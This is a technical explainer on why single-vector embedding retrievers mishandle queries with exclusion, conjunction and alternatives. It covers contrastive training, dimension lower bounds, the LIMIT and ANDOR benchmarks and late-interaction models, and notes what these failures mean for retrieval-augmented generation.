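# Why embedding-based retrievers fail on queries with negation, conjunction and exclusion, and how this affects retrieval-augmented generation

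## How an embedding retriever ranks passages and what a logical query asks of it

Information retrieval is the task of finding the texts in a large collection that meet a user's need, which is usually expressed as a short query. For decades, search systems worked mainly by matching words. Many newer systems instead use embeddings, which are vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers) that a neural network produces from text. An embedding retriever encodes the query and each passage separately, as one vector each, and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Researchers also call it a dense single-vector retriever or a bi-encoder. Such retrievers are often used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from retrieved passages.

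Embedding retrievers are good at finding passages on the right topic, but they are much less dependable when a query sets several conditions or rules something out. A condition is one requirement that a query places on a passage or an entity, such as "grows in the Netherlands". *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) gives the question "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" as an example of a query that rules something out. The running example here is a slightly reworded version, "What flowers other than tulips grow in the Netherlands?"

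A passage about Dutch daffodils satisfies this query. A passage about lavender in Provence does not, because the country is wrong. A passage about Dutch tulips also fails, and it is the difficult case because it is on topic but breaks a condition. Such a passage is called a violating passage.

The violating passage also has higher lexical overlap with the query, meaning that a larger share of their words match. Take two invented sentences, "Tulips are flowers that grow in the Netherlands" and "Daffodils are flowers that grow in the Netherlands". The query's content words are "flowers", "tulips", "grow" and "Netherlands". The tulip sentence contains all four and the daffodil sentence three. The user mentioned tulips only to exclude them, but "other than", which expresses the exclusion, matches nothing in either sentence. An embedding retriever does not count shared words, so it need not favor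 the violating passage. It often does, for reasons that depend on how it produces its vectors.

### From text to a ranked list

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues built DPR, a retrieval system whose basic design is still in use (*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, 2020). They split the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and ran each one through BERT, a language model that produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). They kept the vector at one special position, 768 numbers long, to represent the whole passage. They computed these vectors in advance and stored them in an index built for fast similarity search. When a question arrives, a second BERT network converts it into a vector of the same length, and the index returns the *k* passages that score highest, with *k* typically between 20 and 100.

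DPR's score is the dot product of the two vectors. The other common choice is cosine similarity, which divides out their lengths:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The choice between the cosine and the dot product rarely matters in practice, because the two are equal for vectors of length 1, and nearly all leading retrieval models use such vectors (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025, *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*).

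The passage encoder computes each vector before anyone has typed a query, so it cannot check the passage against the query's conditions. The query encoder has to represent the whole query, including "other than", as a single vector. Comparing the two vectors yields one number, which doesn't show which condition a passage missed. Karpukhin and colleagues knew of more expressive ways to compare a question with a passage, but ruled them out because passage vectors have to be computable ahead of time for the search to cover millions of passages.

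In return, the retriever can match meaning across different words. The DPR paper gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about "the villain Sauron" answers. A word-matching system has trouble finding that passage, while an embedding retriever can place "bad guy" near "villain". On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, DPR ranked a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for the word-matching formula BM25.

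In RAG, the system copies the text of the top *k* passages into the language model's prompt, next to the user's question and usually without the similarity scores. The model writes its answer from this text. If the question excludes tulips, the prompt still presents a passage about Dutch tulips the same way as one about daffodils, and the model has to detect the mismatch itself. If tulip passages fill all *k* places, the daffodil passages never reach the prompt.

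### What contrastive training rewards

A language model fresh from pre-training does not place questions near their answers. Developers get it to do so by contrastive training, which pulls a query's vector towards a relevant passage and pushes it away from others. The usual objective is a loss function called InfoNCE. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, a survey of 35 papers, write it for a query *q*, a relevant passage *p*⁺ and a candidate set *S* that holds *p*⁺ together with some irrelevant passages, the negatives:

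$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,p^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{p\in S}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,p)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total score. Training adjusts the encoders to raise that share towards 1, which brings the loss towards 0. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss concentrates on the other passages that score highest.

Some made-up similarities show the effect on the tulip query when τ is 0.02, the value in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a recent family of embedding models. If the daffodil passage has similarity 0.80 and the only negative is a passage about accounting degrees at 0.30, the loss is practically zero and the encoders learn practically nothing from the example. If the negative is instead a passage about Dutch tulips at 0.82, the loss is about 1.3. Training then pushes the daffodil and tulip passages strongly apart, but only if the tulip passage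 is among the candidates.

The easiest source of negatives is the training batch, where passages relevant to other questions serve as negatives for each question. Karpukhin and colleagues trained this way with 128 questions per batch. A random batch will rarely contain two questions about Dutch flowers, so topic alone nearly always identifies the right passage. They therefore added one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks high but that lacks the answer. Wischounig and colleagues report that on MS MARCO, a large dataset built from Bing queries, BM25 negatives raise the mean reciprocal rank (one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, averaged over queries) from 0.261 to 0.299. Negatives repeatedly retrieved by the model during training raise it to 0.330.

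Even hard negatives train a retriever to handle exclusion only when the query excludes something, and the questions in standard training sets seldom do. Typical examples are "What flower is symbol of endurance?" from MS MARCO and "Who sings Does He Love me with Reba?" from Natural Questions. Van den Elsen and colleagues describe the negation in MS MARCO as minimal. Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023) say in *QUEST* that neither dataset represents queries with several combined constraints well.

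The labels also fit logical queries badly. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), the MS MARCO training set has 532,800 pairs of a query and a relevant passage for 502,900 queries, barely more than one per query. The tulip query has many correct answers. If annotators had marked only the daffodil passage, a search for hard negatives could easily pick up passages about Dutch hyacinths and crocuses, and training would then penalize the retriever for finding them. Ordinary queries have this problem too. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages are relevant. Developers now try to filter such cases out, but the basic method remains in use. *Giga-Embeddings* still uses InfoNCE in all three of its training stages, with hard negatives taken from a set range of retrieval ranks. That procedure selects passages for being close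 to the query, regardless of whether they violate its conditions.

### Other ways to rank

Four other kinds of ranking model serve as comparisons, and they differ in ways that matter for logic.

BM25 scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for passage length. It has no operation for "not". Older Boolean search engines let users type AND, OR and NOT and carried out exactly those operations, but could not rank the results. *BoolQuestions* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how weighted formulas such as BM25 introduced ranking but no longer supported these operators.

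A learned sparse retriever such as SPLADE uses a neural network to represent a text as weights on vocabulary words, including related words not in the text. In the formula that *UEmbed* (2026) gives for SPLADE, every weight is zero or positive, so "tulips" in a query can raise the score of a passage about tulips but never lower it.

A late-interaction retriever such as ColBERT keeps one vector per token. It matches each query token to its most similar passage token and adds up the similarity scores. Here, too, an excluded word can raise the score of a passage the query rules out. In *ExcluIR*, a benchmark of queries that rule something out, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plotted ColBERT's token scores for a query that excluded the band the Decemberists. The band's name matched the unwanted document strongly, while the word "excluding" had no strong match in it.

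A re-ranking model reads the query and a passage together, so it can in principle check each condition against the text. The classic type, the cross-encoder, scores one query-passage pair at a time, while newer systems prompt a large language model to rank a list of passages. Both are too slow to run on a whole collection, so a faster method first retrieves perhaps 100 candidates for the re-ranker to reorder. The re-ranker cannot recover a relevant passage that this first stage missed.

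### Conditions as set operations

A logical query defines its correct results by combining simpler sets. If *A* is everything that meets one condition and *B* is everything that meets another, the correct results are the intersection *A* ∩ *B* for a conjunction, the union *A* ∪ *B* for a disjunction, and the difference *A* \ *B* (what is in *A* but not in *B*) for an exclusion. In the running example, *A* is the flowers that grow in the Netherlands and *B* is tulips.

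Malaviya and colleagues built their QUEST dataset from templates of this kind, and its queries do not always state the logical operation explicitly. "Italian crime films set in the 1970's" is a conjunction without the word "and", while "Non-Palearctic birds of Mongolia" expresses an exclusion with only a prefix. Some queries combine templates, such as "Orchids of Indonesia and Malaysia but not Thailand", which is (*A* ∩ *B*) \ *C*.

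A page either belongs to the set a logical query defines or it doesn't, but an embedding retriever ranks pages by degree of similarity. A film page that is emphatically about Italian crime but set in the 1990s may lie closer to the query than a page that meets both conditions but mentions them only in passing. Such near misses are plentiful. Malaviya and colleagues built their conjunctions from categories with more than 50 members each whose intersection had between 2 and 20, so most entities that meet one condition fail the other.

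Exclusion in a query differs from negation in a passage. The daffodil passage satisfies the tulip query without containing a "not", because it is not about tulips. Negation in a passage reverses a claim. Zhang and colleagues mention a search for "headache" that returns a record stating that the patient has no headache. The query is simple, and the difficulty is in the record. The two overlap in linguistics. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, class "besides" as a kind of negation, alongside "not", prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "refuse". They are still separate problems for a retriever, and a model could improve at one but not the other.

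Exclusion queries are harder to judge when a passage mentions both a correct answer and an excluded one. For example, if a query asks for flowers other than tulips, a passage on Dutch bulb fields might describe both tulips and daffodils. If the system returns entities, the results should include daffodils but not tulips. If it returns passages, a benchmark's designers have to decide whether this passage counts as relevant, and different benchmarks may use different rules.

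### Keeping score

Suppose a collection holds three correct passages for the tulip query, on daffodils, hyacinths and crocuses, and the top four passages a retriever returns are, in order, on Dutch tulips, Dutch daffodils, Turkish tulips and Dutch hyacinths.

Recall@k is the share of all correct results that appear in the top *k*. Two of the three correct passages are in the top four, so Recall@4 is 0.67. Another common measure, nDCG@k, also increases when correct results are ranked higher. Each correct passage at rank *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest possible total. The passages at ranks 2 and 4 add 0.63 and 0.43, and a perfect ranking would total 2.13, so nDCG@4 is about 0.50. If the Dutch tulip passage were removed and everything below it moved up one place, then, assuming the new passage at rank 4 is not about crocuses, nDCG@4 would rise to 0.70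 and Recall@4 would not change.

Both measures treat a passage that the query excludes the same as one that is merely irrelevant. If a passage about canals replaced the one about Dutch tulips, both scores would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing each query with one wanted and one excluded document and counting how often the wanted one ranks higher, which would happen 50% of the time with random ordering.

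Pairwise accuracy is a stricter measure that uses minal pairs, texts that differ only by a small edit that changes the meaning. Van den Elsen and colleagues give the example of "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each passage has its own query, for example "Which box needs a key?" and "Which box can anyone open?", and the retriever succeeds only if it ranks the right passage first for both. Random ranking succeeds 25% of the time. A retriever that is insensitive to the edit tends to rank the same passage first for both queries and score zero, so a result below 25% does not mean that the model has learned the logic backwards.

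### Three candidate explanations

Researchers have offered three accounts of why embedding retrievers do badly on logical queries, and discussions often run them together.

One explanation is that a single vector cannot represent the query's logic. Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions in the vectors limits which sets of top results a retriever can return, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a query vector cannot be close to a wanted document and far from a very similar unwanted one. If this is the main cause, more training data will not fix the problem, and models that keep several vectors per text or process the query and passage together should do better.

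Another explanation is that a vector could encode "other than tulips" well enough, but nothing in the usual training data makes the encoder do so. *BoolQuestions* points out that current systems learn relevance without any Boolean logic in the training objective. Petcu and colleagues add that contrastive loss pushes apart texts with different content, but a statement and its negation have nearly the same content. If this explanation is right, retraining the same architecture on suitable examples should improve it, and the gain should carry over to kinds of logical query it was not trained on.

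The last explanation is that some tests measure shared wording or background knowledge instead of logic, which can make scores too low or too high. A retriever may fail because the test's designers filled the wrong passage with the query's words, or because the texts are unlike its training data. Van den Elsen and colleagues criticise *NevIR* (2023), a benchmark of minimal pairs, for lacking a baseline that would rule out unfamiliar text as the cause. A retriever may also succeed through what Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, call "semantic shortcuts". For example, a model that has learned which films are Italian crime films can do well on a conjunction without enforcing it. If measurement accounts for much of the trouble, scores should change a lot when a test's wording changes but its logic does not.

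The accounts could all be true, each explaining part of the failures, but they would need different remedies: a new architecture, new training data or a better test.

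## What mathematics says a single vector can and cannot represent

A single vector can express an exclusion, as an example with two made-up dimensions shows. Let the first axis stand for flowers that grow in the Netherlands and the second for tulips. A passage on Dutch daffodils then has the vector (1, 0), and a passage on Dutch tulips, which covers both topics equally, has (0.71, 0.71). If the encoder turns "What flowers other than tulips grow in the Netherlands?" into (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is 0.71 with the daffodil passage and 0 with the tulip passage, so the daffodil passage correctly ranks first. If it produces (0.71, 0.71) instead, the tulip passage scores 1 and the daffodil passage 0.71, which is the wrong order. Both query vectors are possible, so the ranking depends on whether the encoder represents "other than tulips" as a negative value on the tulip axis.

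Real passages on neighboring topics have much more similar vectors than these, and Zhang and colleagues base their objection in *ExcluIR* on that similarity. The objection holds for distances, but a correct ranking only requires the daffodil passage to score higher than the tulip passage. Suppose the two passages have a cosine of 0.9. A query vector that points exactly at the daffodil passage scores it 1 and the tulip passage 0.9. Turning the query vector another 32 degrees away from the tulip passage changes the scores to 0.85 and 0.53. This widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.32, but the lower daffodil score makes it easier for an unrelated passage to rank first.

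Conjunction has a different problem, dilution. Take a passage that covers eight topics equally, two of them A and B. Scaled to length 1, its vector has about 0.35 on each of eight axes. Against the natural query vector for "A and B", with 0.71 on each of those two axes, it scores 0.5. A passage about A alone scores 0.71 and ranks higher, even though it meets only one of the two conditions. A query vector with a small positive weight on every other topic would rank this pair correctly, but it would also raise the scores of long passages that never mention B.

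So these small cases rule nothing out. Any real limit must come from needing the same set of passage vectors to work for very many queries at once.

### How many answer sets fit into a given dimension

Weller and colleagues treat this as a counting problem. A collection has *n* passages, and for every group of *k* passages there should be some query vector that ranks exactly that group at the top. How many dimensions *d* does this take? They also require a margin γ: every passage in the group must outscore every passage outside it by at least 2γ, because noise or rounding would wipe out a tiny gap. For vectors of length 1 they prove that

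$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is short. Take two different groups, *R* and *T*, with query vectors *u*<sub>R</sub> and *u*<sub>T</sub>. Some passage *i* is only in *R* and some passage *j* only in *T*. The first query vector scores *i* at least 2γ above *j*, and the second does the reverse. Adding the two inequalities gives

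$$(u_R-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$$

where *v*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>j</sub> are the passage vectors. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. It follows that balls of radius γ drawn around all the query vectors do not overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)<sup>d</sup> such balls fit. Each group of *k* passages needs its own.

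With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard for current models, the formula gives these minimum dimensions:

| Passages in the collection | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The two right-hand columns assume a score margin that no number of dimensions can provide. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) both find that if every group of *k* passages must be retrievable from a large collection, the margin cannot exceed about 1/√*k* in any dimension. A margin of 0.2 is therefore impossible once *k* passes 25. Putting the largest attainable margins into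 the same formula lowers the million-passage entries from 425 to 335 for *k* = 100, and from 3,296 to about 1,900 for *k* = 1,000. For comparison, the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale systems often cut them to fewer than 1,000.

The theorem does not mention "and" or "not", but such operators matter because they let queries pick out more sets of documents. The QUEST query "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", for example, joins two groups of books that otherwise have little in common. Weller and colleagues argue that with enough operators, and passages detailed enough to tell apart, a query could pick out any set of documents. Users will only request a tiny fraction of these sets. QUEST's 325,000 documents allow about 7 × 10<sup>91</sup> sets of 20, and the benchmark has 3,357 queries. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem cannot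 predict which kinds of combination will fail. It therefore gives no reason to expect the tulip query to fail.

### Five dimensions for every pair

To estimate how many dimensions are needed in practice, Weller and colleagues optimized document and query vectors directly, without any text. Each possible pair of documents was the correct answer to one query. For each vector size, they trained the vectors with the InfoNCE loss and added documents until the optimizer could no longer get every query right. They then fitted a cubic curve to these limits, which came from small collections. The curve extrapolates to about 500,000 documents at 512 dimensions, 4 million at 1,024 and 250 million at 4,096. Since no encoder can do better than freely chosen vectors, they treated these figures as a best case and concluded that even the largest embeddings cannot represent all combinations of documents at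 web scale.

The best case requires far fewer dimensions. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point to an older mathematical result that applies when relevant documents can outscore the others by any positive margin, however small. A correct ranking then takes at most 2*k* + 1 dimensions, where *k* is the number of relevant documents per query, regardless of the collection's size. If each query has two relevant documents, five dimensions are enough.

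Their construction numbers the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line. For each query it takes a polynomial that is positive at the relevant documents' numbers and negative at all the others. If documents 3 and 7 are relevant, this one works:

$$G(x)=-(x-2.5)(x-3.5)(x-6.5)(x-7.5)$$

The polynomial *G* equals about 3.9 at both 3 and 7, and it is negative at every other whole number. Each relevant document requires at most two sign changes, so for *k* relevant documents the polynomial has degree at most 2*k* and at most 2*k* + 1 coefficients, which form the query vector. The vector for document *j* holds the powers 1, *j*, *j*², and so on, so its dot product with the query vector is exactly *G*(*j*).

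This construction is impractical for a search engine. Bangachev and colleagues derive the margin it guarantees, which for pairs among 50,000 documents is less than 10<sup>−20</sup>, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. According to *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026), Okajima and Yoshida have proved that the necessary dimension grows with the logarithm of the collection's size when numbers have fixed precision.

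The main theorem of Bangachev and colleagues gives the number of dimensions needed for a good margin. When each query has at most *k* relevant documents among *n*, a dimension on the order of *k* log *n* achieves nearly the best margin that unlimited dimensions would allow for *k* relevant documents. They also prove that the dimension cannot be substantially smaller if every group of *k* documents must be retrievable with such a margin. Because the requirement grows with the logarithm of *n*, going from a million passages to a trillion only doubles it for a fixed *k*. Their proof starts with ideal document vectors in a very high-dimensional space and projects them at random into a smaller one. A query vector that separates the relevant documents from the rest exists as long as certain weighted averages of the document vectors stay far enough from zero, and random projection largely preserves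 the lengths of these averages.

The theorem does not specify the constant in front of *k* log *n*, so it does not guarantee that 1,024 dimensions are enough for any given collection. The margin also shrinks as *k* grows. If every group of 100 passages must be retrievable, the margin is at most about 0.1 at any dimension. There is also an absolute limit when sets can be any size. By Radon's theorem, any 1,026 points in 1,024 dimensions can be split into two groups that no flat boundary separates, so no query vector ranks all of one group above all of the other. With well-chosen vectors, however, this happens only for large groups, because the polynomial construction can retrieve every set of up to 511 passages.

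Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the free-vector experiment with a sigmoid-based training loss, which produced working vectors in much smaller dimensions than InfoNCE did. The breaking points that Weller and colleagues measured therefore reflect the optimization method at least as much as the geometry. They are still informative about real retrievers, because most developers train with InfoNCE.

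### LIMIT and the dispute over its cause

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT based on their theory. Its 50,000 documents are short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes, and its 1,000 queries are simple questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Every query has exactly two correct profiles, which always come from the same group of 46. That is the smallest group with enough pairs (1,035) to give each query a different one.

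Embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions missed most of the correct profiles, according to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, an article on the work. Promptriever placed 19% of the correct profiles in its top 100 results, GritLM 16% and Google's Gemini Embeddings about 10%. The late-interaction model ModernColBERT reached 65% and BM25 nearly 90%. In a reduced version with only the 46 relevant profiles, the best embedding model still placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in the top two. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly.

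BM25 succeeds because the queries and profiles use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the reduced version dropped by more than 89%, falling below those of most of the embedding models. The embedding model Qwen3's score dropped by 38.9%.

LIMIT's queries contain no operator, so the benchmark cannot show how a retriever handles "not". It bears on the first of the three candidate explanations, that a single vector has too little capacity. Each LIMIT query has two correct answers, so vectors with five dimensions can rank the whole benchmark perfectly, and Weller and colleagues' own free vectors solved the reduced version with 12. Models with 1,024 or more dimensions must therefore be failing for some other reason, although Weller and colleagues attributed the failures to limited capacity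 and pointed out that scores rise with dimension.

Many of LIMIT's items consist of more than one token and resemble each other, like "iced tea" and "black tea". S and colleagues built a variant, Atomic LIMIT, from single-token nouns that are as dissimilar as possible. The late-interaction model GTE-ModernColBERT's Recall@2 rose from 27% on LIMIT to 97% on Atomic LIMIT, so the original item names had caused most of its errors. The single-vector model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's Recall@10 rose only from 1.2% to 3.1%.

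Long lists of unrelated hobbies are also rare in ordinary training data. If unfamiliarity were the problem, training on similar profiles should fix it. Weller and colleagues had tried this with a ModernBERT embedding model and saw almost no gain, so they took this as evidence that unfamiliar text was not the cause. S and colleagues got a Recall@10 of 40% and concluded that it was. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) then fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B on 700 of LIMIT's queries. The model learned those perfectly, but its recall on the 300 held-out queries was only 0.068.

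The pool of 46 explains much of this disagreement. A model can raise its score on unseen queries just by learning to return those 46 profiles for any query. The last row below gives the score for returning them in random order.

| Single-vector model and training | Recall@2 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| S and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Weller and colleagues, synthetic queries on other items | – | at most 0.028 |
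| S and colleagues, 848 queries on other items | 0.125 | 0.397 |
| S and colleagues, 800 of LIMIT's 1,000 queries | 0.048 | 0.180 |
| Wikum and colleagues, 700 of LIMIT's 1,000 queries | 0.068 | – |
| Random order among the 46 profiles | 0.043 | 0.217 |

Two of the fine-tuned models are close to chance within the pool of 46 profiles. In both of S and colleagues' fine-tuning runs in the table, Recall@50 was exactly 1, as it would be for a model that always ranked those 46 profiles first. The model trained on 848 queries clearly learned more than that, since its scores range from nearly twice to three times the chance level. S and colleagues also trained on a new set of profiles with different correct pairs, where memorizing the pool could not help, and still got a Recall@10 of 0.39 on the original set. But that run used the test queries, so the items were familiar. After training on LIMIT,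 the single-vector model did much worse on unfamiliar item names, finding none of the correct profiles in Atomic LIMIT, even in the top 100.

Late interaction did not have this difficulty. In the experiment by Wikum and colleagues, the fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT scored 0.998 on the unseen queries, and in the one by S and colleagues, it scored 0.999 on Atomic LIMIT after training on LIMIT. Late interaction can compare the token "quokkas" in the query with the same token in a profile, so an item absent from training poses no special problem. A single-vector encoder instead has to blend 48 items into one vector so that any of them can still be detected.

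S and colleagues put numbers on that blending with a toy model. Each item gets a random direction in *D* dimensions, and a profile's vector is the scaled sum of the directions of its *n* items. A query for one item then scores about 1/√*n* with a profile that contains it, while scores for other profiles scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*D*. The relevant profile therefore stands out by about

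$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

standard deviations. In the corresponding late-interaction model, the number of items enters only through its logarithm, so long profiles do much less harm. This is the dilution of the eight-topic passage again, and it also explains why irrelevant documents "drown out" relevant ones as a collection grows: with more of them, more score high by chance.

Dilution alone does not explain the low scores on LIMIT, though. With 48 items and 1,024 dimensions, the formula gives a typical relevant profile a lead of 4.6 standard deviations, so fewer than one in 50,000 irrelevant profiles should beat it. Adding up random directions should therefore work far better than Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a trained encoder with 1,024 dimensions whose Recall@10 was 1.2%.

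### Capacity the encoders do not use

LIMIT is artificial, so Wikum and colleagues asked whether ordinary benchmarks show the same gap between the recall the document vectors allow and the recall the encoder achieves. They froze an existing model's document vectors. For each query, they ignored the text and used a ranking support vector machine, which looks for a direction separating two groups of points, to search for a query vector that ranks the known relevant documents first. The recall this vector achieves is a lower bound on the recall possible with these document vectors and a perfect query encoder.

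They ran this on 20 datasets: LIMIT; 12 from BRIGHT, where matching questions to documents requires reasoning; and seven from BEIR, a varied collection of search tasks. On 17 of them, the index supported a recall above 95% with both Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model with 768. The three exceptions covered programming questions, arguments for and against controversial claims, and COVID-19 research. In the COVID-19 dataset, a query has 494 relevant documents on average, and Qwen3's index supported a recall of only 74%. This result fits the theory, which predicts trouble when *k* is large.

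The actual query encoders fell far short of these ceilings. After fine-tuning, both models passed 50% recall on unseen queries in only three of the 20 datasets. On BRIGHT, Qwen3 averaged 98% on the queries it had trained on and 25% on unseen queries.

The support vector machine is given the correct answers, and separating two or five documents from the rest is not hard in hundreds of dimensions. Its high ceiling therefore proves that a suitable query vector exists, but not that any reasonable function of the query's text would produce it. The fine-tuning was also modest, since most of the BRIGHT datasets had fewer than 100 training queries, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that better encoders may exist. Still, the results make it hard to attribute failures on queries with few correct answers to the number of dimensions.

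Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can exist and be easy to write down, but be practically impossible to learn. In their construction, a query is a list of *P* yes-or-no entries recording which keywords it contains, and each document has a short binary code. A hidden rule turns the query into a target code, and the relevant documents are those whose codes nearly match it. Each bit of the target code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of keywords from some secret group. A small neural network with one hidden layer can compute this rule perfectly. But a learner that has access to the training data only through slightly inaccurate averages needs a number of them that grows exponentially with *P* to do noticeably better than guessing. Gradient descent is such a learner under certain conditions on precision and batch size.

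The difficulty comes from parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Adding or removing one keyword can flip several bits of the code, so "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" may require entirely different documents. Averaged over many queries, data from different secret rules look the same, so the averages don't help the learner identify the rule.

Shopping does not work like that, and Wikum and colleagues call the task contrived. They also show that a learner who can inspect individual examples can quickly recover the secret rule by solving a system of linear equations built from about 2*P* examples. Parity is also a different operation from "and", "or" and "not". The theorem establishes that learnability can be a barrier separate from geometry, but it does not settle whether exclusion is hard to learn.

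### Requirements with alternatives

A single vector provably needs an enormous number of dimensions to represent logical queries that list several requirements and allow alternatives within each, such as "tulips or daffodils, grown in the Netherlands or Belgium".

In a simple case, each of the four topics (tulips, daffodils, the Netherlands and Belgium) has its own axis, and a passage's vector is the sum of the axes for the topics it covers. Passages on tulips in the Netherlands and on daffodils in Belgium both satisfy the query, while passages comparing tulips with daffodils or the Netherlands with Belgium do not. Whatever weights the query vector puts on the four axes, the scores of the two correct passages add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do the scores of the two incorrect ones. The correct passages therefore cannot both outscore both incorrect ones.

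Adding axes gets around this. With one axis for each combination, such as "tulips and the Netherlands", the query vector can give weight to the four wanted combinations. But *m* requirements with *L* alternatives each need *L*<sup>m</sup> axes, one per combination. A recent proof from the theory of late interaction shows that, in general, no encoding can avoid this growth.

Jayaram (2026) first showed, in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, that the number of dimensions one vector per text needs to reproduce late-interaction scores to within a small error grows steeply as the allowed error shrinks. A month later, Jayaram and colleagues (2026) strengthened the bound in *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds*. However, a retriever only has to rank the right documents first, which does not require reproducing the scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*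 (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference matters. In Jayaram's hard example, a document is irrelevant only if it fails on all of the query's points, so it can be ranked by the number of points on which it succeeds, which a single vector of moderate size can capture.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the dimension a single-vector system needs to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one can grow exponentially with the number of requirements in a query. In their example, each document is a list of *N* properties that it either has or lacks. A query makes *m* requirements, each met by any one of 4*m*² alternatives, and an alternative can be the presence or absence of a property. The system then needs a dimension of at least 2<sup>Ω(m)</sup>. The proof relies on a 2010 theorem by Razborov and Sherstov about sign-rank, which is essentially the smallest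 dimension in which relevant query-document pairs can have positive scores and irrelevant pairs negative ones.

With several vectors per text, a size on the order of *m*<sup>6</sup> is enough. The query has one vector for each requirement, and the document has one for each property. Late interaction takes the best match for each query vector, which implements "or", so a requirement contributes 1/√*L* if at least one of its *L* alternatives holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the requirements implements "and", because a document that meets them all scores 1/√*L*, while one that misses any scores at most (*m* − 1)/*m* of that.

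The theorem is about very large cases. It sets the number of properties per document at *N* = 4 · 17<sup>6</sup> · *m*³, which is about 772 million for two requirements. The notation 2<sup>Ω(m)</sup> also leaves a constant unspecified, so the result gives no usable minimum dimension for two or three requirements. The theorem cannot by itself explain why a retriever fails on the tulip query or on a conjunction of two conditions.

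The several-vector side is idealized too. Each document has a vector for every property it has and every property it lacks, and the system uses the vectors for missing properties to check that something is absent. ColBERT has vectors only for the tokens in the text, and a passage about daffodils contains no token that records the absence of tulips. The theorem is therefore compatible with ColBERT's failures on exclusion.

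To see whether the gap also appears at a realistic scale, Agarwal and colleagues built ANDOR, a benchmark of shopping queries. It has 50,000 products and 20 categories, such as color, material and season, with 20 possible values in each. Every product description covers 11 to 15 of the categories. A query names seven to nine categories and accepts several values for each, for example denim, satin or chiffon as the material. A product must have an accepted value in every named category. Exactly two products satisfy each query. The team designed 26,780 of the others to satisfy some query in all categories but one, so a retriever that rewards partial matches will rank many products highly that fail the query.

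Without fine-tuning, all the models did poorly, but GTE-ModernColBERT's Recall@2 was 1.8 times that of Cohere's Embed v4, the best single-vector model tested, and more than 17 times that of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Fine-tuning on 800 queries helped every model. GTE-ModernColBERT then ranked roughly 90% of the correct products in the top 100 on the queries with the fewest alternatives. Averaged over all settings, its Recall@2 was still about twice that of the fine-tuned single-vector models.

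Agarwal and colleagues consider their test of Jina Embeddings v4 the strongest evidence. This model can output one vector per text or one per token, so they could fine-tune both forms together from the same network and data. The per-token form had about twice the Recall@2 of the single-vector form and 1.6 times its Recall@100.

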